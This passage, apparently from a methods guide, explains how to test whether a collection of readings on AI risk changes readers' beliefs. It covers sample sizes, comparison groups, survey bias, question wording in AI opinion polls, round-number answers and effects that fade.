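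n = [1.96 × √0.48 + 0.84 × √0.475]² / 0.01 ≈ 376.

Four groups of that size need 1,504 people. The number depends heavily on how large an improvement the compiler wants to detect.

| Rise in correct answers | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 55% to 60% | 1,534 |
| 55% to 65% | 376 |
| 55% to 75% | 89 |
| 55% to 81% | 50 |

A test with groups of 50 can therefore reliably detect only a very large improvement. It would detect a real rise from 55 to 65 percent about 17 percent of the time, and would then exaggerate it, because with so few people the difference has to reach about 19 points to count as significant. A compiler who can recruit only 50 readers will learn more from interviewing 15 of them than from running the test.

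Perceived consensus is easier to change than belief, so testing for a change in it takes fewer people. The 27-country climate experiment found an effect of 0.47 standard deviations on perceived consensus, which a test could detect with about 72 people in each group. The effect on worry was 0.05 standard deviations, which would take about 6,300 people in each group to detect.

Detecting harm can take more people than detecting a benefit. If the share who agree that experts know nothing rose from 20 to 25 percent, a test would need 1,094 people in each group to detect the rise reliably. With 376 in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points either way. A compiler who finds no significant rise should report that margin rather than claim that the collection confused nobody.

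### How such tests go wrong

A test without a comparison group, like the Harvard surveys, can't show what caused a change. In *The effect of a decision aid intervention on decision making*, the share of people who could identify the best ways to prevent heart disease rose from 54 to 82 percent after they used a decision aid, but the figures come only from people who used it. For the same reason, *Effectiveness of decision aids for female BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers* gives little weight to a rise in knowledge in another study.

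People who volunteer to read about AI risk are also likely to be more interested and better informed than the intended audience. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it only makes the groups comparable with each other. The compiler can detect the problem in the answers people give beforehand. If 90 percent already know how the experts are divided, there is almost no room for improvement. A trial of a decision aid for women with a high genetic risk of cancer found no large change in knowledge, and the researchers thought good counselling had already taught the women most of what the aid contained. At the Harvard talk, too, nearly everyone agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

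Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find. The compiler can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, and check whether those who guessed correctly changed their answers more. The compiler can also recruit people for "a study of news articles" and include questions on subjects the text never mentions, since those answers shouldn't change.

In an April 2023 poll about pausing some AI research, Rethink Priorities tried to avoid pushing people towards a "yes". It told respondents that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and that others disagreed, whereas YouGov had said in one version that more than 1,000 wanted one. Rethink Priorities found 51 percent support, compared with 58 to 61 percent in YouGov's versions. But YouGov also mentioned the opposing view in one version and still found 60 percent support, so the wording may not explain the whole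 difference.

Embarrassment can also distort answers, so Rethink Priorities asked people what percentage of other Americans would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 percent, while 9 percent said so themselves. Some people may have hidden their own view, but they may just as easily have overestimated how many others would give that answer.

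#### What readers take "AI" to mean

In 2025, Ipsos found Americans almost evenly divided on whether products that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while a Pew survey found 50 percent more concerned than excited and 10 percent more excited than concerned. Second Raven tried to explain the contrast in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*. The firm asked 500 US adults the Ipsos question, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT and how useful they personally found them. Another 36 percent had considered effects on society, such as lost jobs.

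| What people considered | More benefits | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| Effects on society as well | 31% | 39% |

The gap is large, but Second Raven sells this kind of interview and interpreted the gap generously. People explained their answers after giving them, so those who already disliked AI may have mentioned society to justify their answers. The firm also didn't repeat the Pew question. It found that 50 percent agreed and 20 percent disagreed, quite different from the 42 and 41 percent that Ipsos had found.

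Other polls also suggest that the way a question describes AI affects the answers. A Monmouth University poll in early 2023 described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9 percent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A Rethink Priorities poll a few months later found 48 percent, but it also offered more possible answers, so the difference can't all be attributed to the description. A test of a collection should define AI in the question and ask at least some readers what they pictured.

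Questions also need to define the outcome and the period. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 9 percent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50. When YouGov asked without a time limit, 44 percent called it very or somewhat likely. Readers may answer two such questions differently because the time limits differ, without having changed their minds.

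#### Round numbers

The most common answer can be far from the median. In Rethink Priorities' poll on the 2023 statement, the most common answer was 1 percent and the median was 15 percent. If 30 of 100 readers say 1 percent, 19 say 10, 11 say 15, 20 say 30 and 20 say 50, the median is 15 percent, although only 11 readers gave that answer.

Suppose the collection leads everyone who said 1 to say 5, and everyone who said 50 to say 30. Half the readers have changed their estimates and the extremes have moved closer together, but the median is still 15. A compiler who plots all the answers will see the change, along with any spikes at 1, 10 and 50. Some people who answer 50 may mean only that they have no idea, and a follow-up question can identify them.

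#### Effects that fade

Most tests question people right after they read, when they remember the most. In the trial by Downs and colleagues, women who had watched the video were less likely than the others to report having sex during the first three months. Over the next three months the difference was no longer significant, even though the women who had watched the video had been able to see parts of it again.

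A compiler should question both the readers and the comparison group again after a few weeks to see whether any gain lasts. Including the comparison group matters because both groups will have seen the same news in between. The follow-up may need many more people than the first test. If half of a 10-point gain in correct answers disappears, reliably detecting the remaining 5 points would take 1,534 people in each group. A test that began with 376 in each group would detect them only about 28 percent of the time, even if everybody came back. If a quarter of participants don't return, the compiler needs to start with about 2,046 in each group, and has to check whether the people who left were the ones who had found the collection confusing.
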